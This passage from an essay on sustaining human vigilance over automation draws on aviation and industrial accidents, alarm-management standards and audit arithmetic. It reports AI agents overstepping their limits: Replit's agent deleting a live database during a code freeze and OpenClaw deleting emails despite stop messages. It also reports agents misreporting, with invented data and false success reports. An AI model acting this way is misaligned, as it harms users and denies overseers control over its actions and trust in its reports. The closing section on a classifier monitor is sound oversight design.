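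At first, the only sign of this was the word "RETARD" on the pilots' displays. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, explains that the same word appears in an ordinary descent. Air traffic control had also brought the plane in above its descent path, so the pilots wanted it to slow down and descend. For 70 seconds it did what they expected. To discover the fault, they had to notice that the plane did not stop slowing down when it should have.

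The speed then fell below the target while the crew was finishing the landing checklist. The frame around the airspeed reading changed colour and flashed, but the pilots did not react until the controls shook at 460 feet to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. When the captain took over, the autothrottle apparently pulled the throttles back, and by the time the captain applied full power the plane was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

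The crew knew that something was wrong with the left altimeter. A landing-gear warning had sounded at 8,000 feet, where it made no sense, and the captain had said "Radio Altimeter". Dekker suggests that they may have thought using the right-hand autopilot protected them from the fault. That would have been a sensible precaution, but the autothrottle, which controls the engines, always took its height from the left altimeter, and nothing in their manuals or training explained this.

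According to DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*, investigators initially found that the fault had already appeared twice in the plane's last eight landings. The Dutch Safety Board describes two similar incidents shortly before the accident. The pilots did not report them because the fault didn't recur on the flight home and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. None of the 550 safety reports that Turkish Airlines received from its cockpit crews in 2008 mentioned the altimeters or an unexpected cut in power during an approach. At other airlines too, flight data showed several times as many faulty readings as pilots had reported.

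The missing reports mattered more to the people who could have fixed the fault than to the pilots of flight 1951, since nothing suggests that the pilots checked less because they were used to it. Boeing received about 13,000 technical reports a year on this family of aircraft, and very few of them concerned altimeter faults that affected the automatic flight system. In 2004, its safety review board considered two cases in which a false height had triggered the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to recover.

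In the terms of the clerk's decision, unreported failures made *p*, the chance of a failure, look smaller than it was. Boeing's confidence that pilots would recover also lowered its estimate of *L*, the expected loss. This resembles the hypothesis, but the people who underestimated the danger were not the ones watching the instruments.

### A fuel gauge that had stuck 14 times

Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, is a clear case of people getting used to a quiet failure. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck, so the control room's screen showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising. By 5:37 a.m. the tank was overflowing. A cloud of vapour spread and exploded shortly after 6 a.m. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

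*Buncefield*, the account by the British regulators (the Competent Authority), explains that the tank's three high-level alarms failed to sound because they all used the reading from the stuck gauge. A separate switch should have stopped the flow if the petrol rose too high. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor that installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off. Staff tested the switch periodically without knowing that this could leave it disabled.

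Supervisors could have noticed that the level had stopped rising, but they had only one screen, which could fully display one tank at a time. Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four windows. The supervisors also couldn't see how fast petrol was arriving through that pipeline. If it was flowing into the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour, the rate before a late increase to 900, the tank received about 1.4 million litres between the gauge sticking and the overflow. That is almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, yet the gauge showed no rise, and nothing in the control room compared its reading with the inflow.

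The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes the maintenance contractor came to fix it, but nobody found the cause. Staff recorded some of the episodes but did not enter them in the site's defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. Eight supervisors worked in shifts, so each may have dealt with only a few of the episodes.

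HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies later had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. A judge blamed the companies' failings partly on "a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". Even apart from the dispute over whether complacency explains anything, the word doesn't fit all of the staff well. Supervisors brought an alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full. One asked for a second back-up switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. These staff knew about the misses and took extra precautions, as people did in the alarm experiments.

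They still relied on alarms to control the filling, and they were working up to 84 hours a week at a depot that handled four times as much fuel as in its early days. The Competent Authority argues that the unreliable gauge also made the site depend more on the separate switch, which didn't work.

The final failure was the same as the earlier ones, but this time nobody noticed before the tank was full, and the switch did not stop the flow. Buncefield shows that past losses can be a poor guide to *L*, since fourteen stuck gauges had required little more than some staff time and visits from a contractor. Because the failures were all the same, Buncefield can't show whether familiarity with one kind of failure makes people miss another.

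### Two agents that deleted data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

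Lemkin already knew that the agent misbehaved before he discovered the deletion on the ninth day. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his earlier complaints of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", but he still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day. In a post on the ninth day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he recalled being excited to get back to work the previous morning despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes".

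The earlier failures were wrong actions that the user could see. Lemkin had noticed the agent breaking the same rule it later broke more seriously, but he kept using the agent because he valued its other work. Continuing to use an agent despite known failures is also a risk, but it differs from the one in the hypothesis.

Lemkin did check one of the agent's claims afterwards, that the database could not be restored. According to Vanlightly's blog, Lemkin tried to restore it anyway and got his data back.

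The second incident involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence lab, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts from February 2026. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails in her mailbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails instead. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., she sent messages telling it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. According to the agent, it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

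Yue was still watching the agent closely enough to notice this wrong action within minutes. Her trust had affected an earlier decision, which was to give the agent access to her real mailbox. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that Yue said she had become overconfident because the same process had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox". None of the other cases includes such a direct statement that a good record made someone less careful. But her account may be simplified, because she wrote it on social media while other engineers were asking how a safety specialist could have let this happen.

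Yue thought the real mailbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of the conversation to save space, and that the agent lost her instruction when this happened. If she was right, she had learned almost nothing about this danger from weeks of success on the small mailbox, because it had never been large enough to trigger compaction. The invoice clerk's 181 clean checks have the same limitation if they all come from ordinary weeks and the agent makes its mistakes at the end of the quarter.

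The cause isn't certain, however. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. The agent later wrote that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This doesn't fit her explanation, but an agent's account of its own behaviour is too unreliable to settle the question.

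Losing an instruction without warning would be a quiet failure, like the ship's GPS losing its satellite signal. But it happened only once, just before the deletions, so Yue can't have learned from it to check less.

### How well the cases fit

| Case | What happened beforehand | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Buncefield | The gauge stuck 14 times, and someone got it working each time | Repeated quiet failures, followed by another of the same kind |
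| Flight 1951 | The altimeter fault recurred, and pilots often didn't report it | Repeated quiet failures before a wrong action, but no evidence that this crew had relaxed |
| Royal Majesty | The GPS worked well for years, and its known faults were loud | A good record before the ship went off course |
| OpenClaw | The agent worked well on a test mailbox for weeks | A good record before a wrong action |
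| Replit | The user saw the agent break rules and invent data | Neither |

Flight 1951 most closely matches the order of events in the hypothesis. Quiet failures came first and a harmful wrong action followed, but nothing shows that the failures led to the action by changing the crew's checking.

### What accident reports leave out

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because investigators choose cases by their outcome. Suppose 1,000 firms use invoice agents, and in 800 of them the clerk has become used to skipped invoices. Ten firms then lose money to a serious wrong payment, and eight of those ten have such a clerk. An investigator who visited only those ten firms would find the habit in 80% of them and might well blame it. But the risk is 1% in both groups, with eight losses among the 800 firms where the clerk has the habit and two among the 200 where the clerk doesn't.

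To find that out, the investigator would also have to visit firms where nothing went wrong, which accident investigators rarely have reason to do. If the contractor at Buncefield had repaired the gauge in November, there would probably be no public record that it had stuck. News reports about agents are even more selective. Yue's story spread partly because of her job, whereas an agent that wrongly archives three of an accountant's emails is unlikely to make the news.

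Hindsight also makes neglected checks look more obvious than they were. Dekker distinguishes information that was physically available from information people could realistically have noticed, given their other tasks and what they knew. The letters "DR" were on a screen aboard the Royal Majesty for 34 hours. Whether an officer should have noticed them depends partly on how often that screen had shown anything worth reading.

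The two reports on flight 1951 show how much this can affect the conclusions. The Dutch Safety Board emphasises that the crew failed to monitor the airspeed and, because they had not finished the checklist, should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet. Dekker found no convincing evidence that they had rushed the approach. He also objected to the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which he thought amounted to telling pilots to mistrust the machine and "stare harder at it".

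The Board is probably right that following the rule would have prevented the crash, but that doesn't explain why a captain with almost 11,000 hours on this type of aircraft continued, or show how often other crews do the same and land safely. Findings about equipment are less vulnerable to hindsight. Investigators can establish that a depth alarm set to three metres would have sounded, and they don't need to judge what a reasonable officer would have noticed to do so.

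The hypothesis is largely about motives, which are the hardest part of an accident to establish. The pilots of flight 1951 died, so Dekker had to infer what they believed from recordings and their training. The NTSB wrote only that the ship's officers "may have believed" a second source of position was unnecessary.

The investigation of flight 1951 partly overcame the selection problem. Flight recorders had captured faulty altimeter readings on flights that landed safely, so investigators knew that pilots had reported only some of them. A firm could get similar evidence about its invoice agent by comparing the mailbox, ledger and bank records for several ordinary months, as well as for the month when €14,000 went missing.

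## Alarms and signals that make inaction visible

The officers on the Royal Majesty got a one-second chirp when their GPS failed, and the supervisors at Buncefield got no alarm. A firm could try to prevent failures from going unnoticed by making its invoice agent report everything it fails to do, but the clerk would then get many messages. An agent that skips one invoice in 50 sends 20 reports for every 1,000 invoices it receives. If it also reports each advertisement it ignored and each database query it repeated, the clerk may see hundreds of messages, only one of which concerns a payment to the wrong supplier. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users or miss critical failures.

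Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades, and their industry bodies have written detailed rules about what deserves an alarm.

### What control rooms count as an alarm

Three documents set the usual practice for alarm systems. EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), is a guide from a British association of engineering firms. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is the international standard.

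The central rule of alarm management guidance is that an alarm must require a response. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) is a regulator's guidance for offshore platforms and draws on EEMUA's work. It classes a status change that never needs a response as an event, which belongs in a log. IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) gives "pump stopped" as an example of a normal event that should not appear as an alarm.

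For the invoice agent, "no invoices arrived on Sunday" is normally an event, but "skipped an email that had a link but no attachment" is an alarm because somebody has to fetch the invoice. Under the Norwegian guidance, a purely mental response also counts. This weakens the rule, because a designer could defend almost any message by saying the clerk ought to think about it. Asking what the clerk would do after reading the message is a safer test.

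The clerk also needs time to respond. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that operators should be able to carry out their response before the situation gets worse. If the agent flags a payment at 2:00 a.m. and sends it at 2:01, the clerk can't act on the warning in time, so the agent would have to hold the payment until the clerk arrives.

Whether an event needs a response often depends on what else is happening. A stopped pump is normal during a shutdown but a problem when the pump should be running. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate therefore wants alarm systems to adapt to the situation. In an emergency shutdown, the main display should hide the expected alarms from stopping pumps and show the valve that failed to close. Its guidance also suggests raising an alarm when an expected alarm does not occur. Both methods detect inaction, and both require the designer to specify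 beforehand what should happen.

When one fault causes many others, the guidance recommends showing the cause and moving the consequences to a more detailed display. The agent did roughly this on Thursday when it sent one message about the database with a list of 17 invoices, instead of 17 messages.

Alarms also need to have few priority levels. The Norwegian guidance recommends at most four in a plant, with each alarm's level based on how much harm the operator can prevent and how soon they must act. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. High priority might go to a payment held because the supplier's bank details have changed, medium to an unfinished run, and low to a skipped invoice that isn't due for three weeks.

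### How many alarms a person can handle

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the targets from the three documents.

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
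| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than about ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. ISA-18.2, as quoted in exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room*, uses similar reasoning and warns that operators are more likely to miss alarms when the rate stays above the maximum.

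The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows how dangerous a flood of alarms can be. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units. According to HSE's investigation report, a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid backed up and overfilled the knock-out drum, a vessel in the flare system, and the drum's outlet pipe broke. About five hours after the storm disturbed the units, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

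The false valve reading resembles the agent's false report that it had posted an invoice. But the operators at Milford Haven had far too many alarms, unlike the supervisors at Buncefield, who had too few. HSE describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or 25 a minute, which is 25 times the peak rate in the table. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate expects that operators will give up on an alarm system that produces more than ten alarms a minute. Its guidance, published seven years after the explosion, gives the high-level alarm on a flare knock-out drum as an example of an alarm that should always be visible in its own fixed place.

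These rates suit large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. An invoice clerk reads all of the night's alarms together in the morning, so a limit per morning makes more sense than a limit per minute. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate and the clerk has half an hour, the limit is three alarms per morning.

Several clerks who share one channel may need a lower limit. When three operators share an alarm horn, exida points out, each has to spend time working out whose alarm it is. Separate tones solve this in a control room, and separate inboxes might do the same in an office.

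### Why most alarms about rare errors are false

Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's payments is wrong, and a program checks each payment before it goes out. The program flags 90% of wrong payments and only 1% of correct ones. In signal detection theory, its *d′* is about 3.6, so it is a far better detector than the aid in the earlier example, which had a *d′* of 1.09.

Out of 1,000 payments, the program flags an average of 0.9 wrong ones and 9.99 correct ones (1% of 999). Therefore, about 8% of its alarms are true (0.9/(0.9 + 9.99)).

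Catching more of the wrong payments would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. If the program flagged all of them, the share would be 9%. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 correct payments, while still catching 90% of the wrong ones, would raise it to 47%. The share falls as the agent becomes more reliable. If only one payment in 10,000 were wrong, fewer than 1% of alarms would be true at the original false-alarm rate.

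The alarm is still worth its cost. At forty payments a night, the clerk gets about 11 alarms in 25 nights, far below any limit in the standards. Investigating them takes less than two hours, which costs about €55 at €30 an hour, and gives a 90% chance of stopping each €14,000 mistake. But after ten false alarms, the clerk may stop investigating.

Reports of inaction can make this more likely. If the 20 skipped invoices produce the same kind of message as the flagged payments, the clerk gets about 31 messages, and only one in 34 concerns a wrong payment. Even though the reports of skipped invoices are true, the clerk learns from them that these messages are rarely urgent.

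### Crying wolf

Aircraft designers accept false alarms to avoid misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and describes it as the norm in safety-related work. People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, which Breznitz studied in the 1980s.

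People usually respond to unreliable alarms some of the time. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all of them or none. If half the alarms are true, someone who matches that rate will respond to about half of them, and so ignore about half of the real problems.

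A clerk who investigated a random 8% of the payment alarms would catch only about 7% of wrong payments, although the program flags 90% of them. A stricter threshold could work better. With the same *d′*, the program could flag 70% of wrong payments and only one in 1,000 correct ones. About 41% of its alarms would then be true, and a clerk who investigated a random 41% of them would catch 29% of wrong payments.

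Another solution, which researchers have proposed for pilots, is an alarm that shows how likely it is to be true. The program could mark payments above the strict threshold as "probable" errors and those between the two thresholds as "possible" errors.

| Alarm | Share of alarms that are true | Wrong payments caught if the clerk investigates every alarm | Wrong payments caught if the clerk matches |
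|---|---|---|---|
| One low threshold | 8% | 90% | 7% |
| One high threshold | 41% | 70% | 29% |
| Two levels | 41% of "probable", 2% of "possible" | 90% | 29% |

In this calculation, the two-level alarm does at least as well as either single threshold, whichever way the clerk behaves. It works only if the levels are accurate. To set them, the firm would need records of past errors, for which a language model's own statement that it is "fairly sure" is a poor substitute.

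The calculation may overstate the harm from false alarms. The participants who matched their responses saw alarms that were true much more often than 8% of the time, so applying the pattern to the clerk is a guess. The clerk can also check an alarm by opening the purchase order, and people in experiments by Manzey and colleagues ignored fewer alarms when they could check them. Research on drivers is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which people complied with collision warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

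*Why does my scheduled AI agent report success but do nothing?*, by AgentKit Works, describes a case that closely fits the cry-wolf effect. A program that supervised the company's scheduled agents sent five alerts in one day, four of them wrong because it had counted one shared worker as three separate jobs. The next day part of the system did fail, and the company ignored the alert because it looked like the others. The company now sends only alerts it can prove. AgentKit Works sells tools for unattended agents, so it has a reason to publicise such problems, but this account doesn't flatter it.

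### Building a signal for missing work

An agent that has stopped can't be relied on to report it, so something else has to detect it. The first step is to define what the run should have produced. AgentKit Works found that three of its jobs had been recorded as successful for days while they wrote nothing. It now makes each job declare which files it must write, and treats a run that writes none of them as a failure, even if the program exits without an error. For the invoice agent, the output to check is the ledger entries, because the agent can write a summary without posting anything.

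Next, a separate program looks for those entries after the run and sends a heartbeat signal only if it finds them. The agent shouldn't send the heartbeat itself, because if it mistakes "submitted" for "posted", it will make the same mistake when deciding whether to send it.

The heartbeat goes to a monitor instead of the clerk because a nightly message that needs no response is an event, not an alarm. The monitor contacts the clerk only if no heartbeat has arrived by a deadline. If healthy runs finish by 3:30 a.m. on 99 nights in 100, a 3:30 deadline would cause three or four false alarms a year. A 6:00 deadline would probably cause fewer and still leave time before the clerk starts work.

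The monitor must also use the time a job actually ran. AgentKit Works found two jobs that ran six and twelve hours late but recorded their scheduled time, which helped make dead jobs look healthy. The monitor can also fail, like the automatic checks in Wu's assistant, which had been running empty commands for months. Withholding a heartbeat once a month would show whether the alarm still works.

A heartbeat doesn't reveal a single skipped invoice. Detecting one requires comparing the number of items expected with the number completed, and the expected number must come from a source other than the agent. For example, the mail server might show that 41 emails arrived, while the ledger and the list of rejected or held items account for only 40. If the agent supplied both numbers, they would probably agree even if it had skipped an invoice, just as the autopilot and the GPS receiver agreed on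 the Royal Majesty.

Totals can also match by accident. If the agent skips one invoice and posts another twice, 41 emails still produce 41 entries. Matching each email to its own entry finds both errors. AgentKit Works recommends comparing its list of jobs with the record of runs in both directions, to find jobs that should have run but didn't and runs of jobs that aren't on the list.

The last signal is a separate status for "nothing done". Without it, a night with no invoices produces no ledger entries and therefore no heartbeat, so the clerk gets a false alarm. When the agent records this status, the checking program can report that the agent did nothing and no emails arrived. If the agent did nothing but 41 emails arrived, the clerk gets an alarm. The status should also distinguish "nothing to do" from "unable to do it", because only the second needs a response.

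| Failure | Heartbeat after verified output | Count of emails against ledger entries | "Nothing done" status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run never starts | Catches it at the deadline | Catches it, if the count runs separately | Misses it if the agent has to write the status |
| The agent searches a renamed folder and finds nothing | Catches it | Catches it, if the count covers the whole mailbox | Records it, but the count shows that it is a problem |
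| The agent skips one invoice sent as a link | Misses it, because other invoices went through | Catches it, if the count includes emails without attachments | Misses it |
| The agent reports one invoice as posted, but the ledger has no entry | Misses it, unless it verifies every invoice | Catches it | Misses it |
| The agent posts and pays one invoice twice | Misses it | Catches it, unless a skipped invoice cancels out the extra entry | Misses it |
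| The agent pays the wrong supplier | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The count catches the most problems, but it needs a reliable expected number. An invoice agent has one because each task starts with an email, and the emails can be counted. An agent asked to "look out for unusual spending" has no expected number, because nobody knows how many unusual items there were to find. The count also can't detect an invoice that the supplier never sent, although checking against a list of suppliers who bill every month could.

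### What a heartbeat can't show

None of these signals detects the payment to the wrong supplier. A heartbeat shows that the agent produced a result, but gives no evidence that the result is correct. If the agent makes forty payments a night and one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of at least one wrong payment on a given night is 3.9%. A heartbeat that is equally likely to arrive whether or not a payment is wrong leaves that chance unchanged.

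The clerk can easily read a green light next to "invoice run" as "the invoices are fine", although nobody designed the monitor to detect wrong payments. A message such as "41 emails received, 41 accounted for, bank details not checked" can help because it is a narrower claim than "all OK", but the clerk may stop reading the last phrase after a few weeks.

Better signals for inaction could remove a reason to check the agent's work. The clerk may keep opening invoices and payment records to find skipped invoices, and may stop if a program counts them instead. No experiment seems to have tested this, but a firm that adds a heartbeat and a count can't assume that the clerk will check bank details as often as before. It could measure how often the clerk opens those details before and after the change.

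### Stopping safely and stopping silently

Without the agent's message, Thursday's stop would have been silent inaction, but to stop safely the agent also has to leave the work in a known state. If it sends a payment to the bank and stops before recording it in the ledger, the next night it will see the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. To prevent this, the agent should record the payment as pending before sending it, and attach a unique reference so that the bank can reject a duplicate.

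Partnership on AI recommends that monitoring systems halt an agent or bring in a person when they detect a problem. It also argues for stronger controls on actions that are hard to reverse, such as transferring money, deleting records and sending messages. For the clerk, this favours holding a flagged payment rather than sending it and raising an alarm afterwards. The agent can still make the other 39 payments.

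Blocking work can also make people act on a warning. AgentKit Works ran a weekly accuracy check that produced 38 reports. Nobody read them, and the same findings recurred every week. AgentKit Works then made any finding left unresolved beyond a grace period block the next release. People can't overlook a blocked release, but a false alarm left unresolved can now block one too.

Whether to hold a flagged payment depends on how much harm the delay would do. If 8% of flagged payments are wrong and each wrong one loses €14,000, sending a flagged payment has an expected loss of €1,120. Holding it overnight usually costs much less. But if the payment is an insurance premium due at midnight, and missing it would leave a warehouse uninsured, holding it could do more harm than sending it. Delaying wages could also do more harm, as could stopping an agent that watches for fraud, since fraud can continue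 while the agent is stopped.

Staff at Milford Haven made the opposite mistake. HSE's investigators found that they had tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. Someone facing hundreds of alarms will struggle to make that decision well, and an agent working at 2:00 a.m. has nobody to ask. The firm can decide beforehand, for each kind of payment, whether the agent should hold it, send it, or wake somebody up.

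## Ways to keep checks going when most find nothing

None of those signals would have revealed Wednesday's payment to the wrong supplier. To catch it, a person or program has to compare the payment with the purchase order. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, that comparison will almost always find nothing. Remedies can make errors seem less rare to the clerk, help each check catch more errors, direct checks to where a mistake would do the most harm, or make checking so easy that it no longer depends on anyone's patience.

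### Meeting the failure in training

People who see an automated aid make wrong diagnoses during training check its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who are only warned that it might fail (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008).

In that experiment, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the final test (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). About three-quarters did so in the companion experiment, where the training had included missed faults but no wrong diagnoses. The gap appears to support training on the right kind of failure, though training can't explain all of it. Even if every error in the first experiment came from the untrained group, that group's rate would have been only 42%, assuming the two groups were the same size. Chance or some other difference between the experiments must account for the rest.

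People who check thoroughly catch more errors. In the companion experiment, Bahner and colleagues found that participants who spotted the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading that could have proved it wrong.

Bahner and colleagues recommend training people on a failure of each function the automation performs. For the invoice clerk, that means seeing at least a skipped invoice, an invoice wrongly reported as posted and a payment to the wrong supplier. The training can be short. Their participants practised with the aid for only an hour, and two missed faults were enough to change how they monitored it. However, they were tested the same day, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until a real error months later. A firm can also rehearse only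 failures that someone has thought of.

### Doing some of the work by hand

Temporarily returning an automated task to people can also restore their attention. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers fly three 30-minute sessions while automation handled the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, people took over only if they had been monitoring poorly, and control groups never took over.

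All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had the chance to take over caught significantly more. The manual work may have given them practice, reminded them that gauges go wrong, or got them used to looking. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so the benefit may not last beyond that.

If matching an invoice by hand takes five minutes, matching all forty would take over three hours, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Matching four would take twenty minutes. The clerk would keep the skill that Bainbridge feared operators would lose, but probably wouldn't learn much about errors, because four ordinary invoices rarely contain an error.

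*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people record their own decision before they see the agent's. In the West Point experiment, where participants answered first, few changed their answers to follow wrong advice. If the clerk picks the supplier for those four invoices before looking at the agent's choice, the practice also serves as an independent check.

### Planting errors

Airport security screeners face much the same problem as the clerk, because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners get a message when they find the picture, and also when they fail to find it within a set time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

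Planting pictures of threats in X-ray images of bags makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide, and measures how well screeners detect threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe using it to measure detection performance as common practice at airports. But if the planted pictures look artificial, screeners may learn to spot the editing instead of the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images do look artificial, which could undermine the method.

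A firm could plant one wrong payment in every 200 on the clerk's review list, or one every five nights. The planted entry must exist only on that list, so that no money moves if the clerk misses it. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, approving the dangerous command likewise did nothing.

A clerk who checks every payment would then find a wrong one about every four nights instead of every 25. That may still be too rare to make checking feel worthwhile. If the clerk remembers the last nine checks and each check catches 80% of errors, the chance that at least one of the nine found an error is about 4%. The message after each miss may matter more, because it lets the clerk see a consequence of skipping a check.

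The firm could also use planted errors to measure *d* instead of guessing it. A clerk whose checks catch 80% of errors should find about 16 of 20 planted errors, while one whose checks catch 39% should find about eight. If the firm planted one error every five nights, it would know after 100 nights which rate was closer to the truth.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. It also warns that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well instead of checking carefully. A clerk who knows that the planted errors are always wrong account numbers might check only the account numbers.

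The paper suggests testing agents in a similar way, by giving them a task they can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file. The invoice firm could send its agent a test invoice as a web link and check whether the summary mentions the invoice.

### A second person, a warning and a sense of responsibility

If two people each independently miss half the errors, together they should miss only a quarter. To test whether a partner helps, Skitka had 48 students do the simulated flight task alone and 96 do it in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems.

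The pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions. If two students had checked independently, each missing errors at that rate, and either could have stopped an error, a pair would have followed about 1.8. Having a second person to catch errors gave the co-pilots a reason to watch less closely. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, in which people try less hard when they share a task. In one such study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

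The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students told that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told that they must verify them followed 3.31. Those who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

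None of the training reduced omission errors, likely because an instruction prompts people to check, but nothing prompts them when the system is silent. Teaching students about the errors takes little effort and prevented about a third of commission errors, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The experiment had only four flights of about eight minutes each, too short to show whether the effect fades.

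Holding professional pilots more accountable for their performance on simulated flights had no significant effect in a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. This may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. A firm shouldn't expect much from adding "you are responsible for all payments" to the clerk's job description.

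### Random audits and targeted checks

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, one of which contains a wrong action, and an auditor examines 100 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes that run is 10%. If the auditor recognises 80% of the errors in the runs they examine, they have an 8% chance of finding this one.

A clean audit is also weak evidence that all is well. If 28 of the 1,000 runs were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all, however good the auditor. Random audits are much better at revealing frequent problems. With ten wrong runs, the auditor who recognises 80% of errors would have a better than even chance of finding at least one.

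The same 100 checks would catch more wrong payments if the firm used them on risky payments. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 payments and picks 100 to check because they are large, use changed bank details, or go to a supplier whose name resembles another's. If a wrong payment has a 70% chance of being in that group, and a check has an 80% chance of spotting it there, checking the whole group catches it 56% of the time.

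| How the firm uses 100 checks | Chance of catching the one wrong payment |
|---|---|
| 100 payments at random | 8% |
| All 100 risky payments | 56% |
| 80 of the risky payments, and 20 at random from the rest | 45% |

Targeting works better than chance only if the risky group contains more than its 10% share of the errors. The firm can't learn whether it does by checking only that group, because it would never see errors elsewhere. The third option gives up about 11 percentage points to keep checking the rest. Those 20 random checks will rarely catch an error, but over many months they could reveal an unexpected type of mistake.

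Checks on how the agent categorized an expense can wait, because someone can correct the ledger later, but checks on payments should happen before the money leaves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* uses the term "action gating" for checking before a step in this way, so that the agent can't take a consequential step until someone has verified it.

### An automated reviewer

Software can check every action without the boredom that makes people less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate language model, called the classifier, that replaces routine permission requests. The agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without review, because these actions either change nothing or leave a record the user can inspect. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

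The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence its decision. A fast first stage, which errs towards blocking, flags suspicious actions. A slower second stage reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to block it. The classifier blocks actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or changing shared systems without review, unless the user has authorised them.

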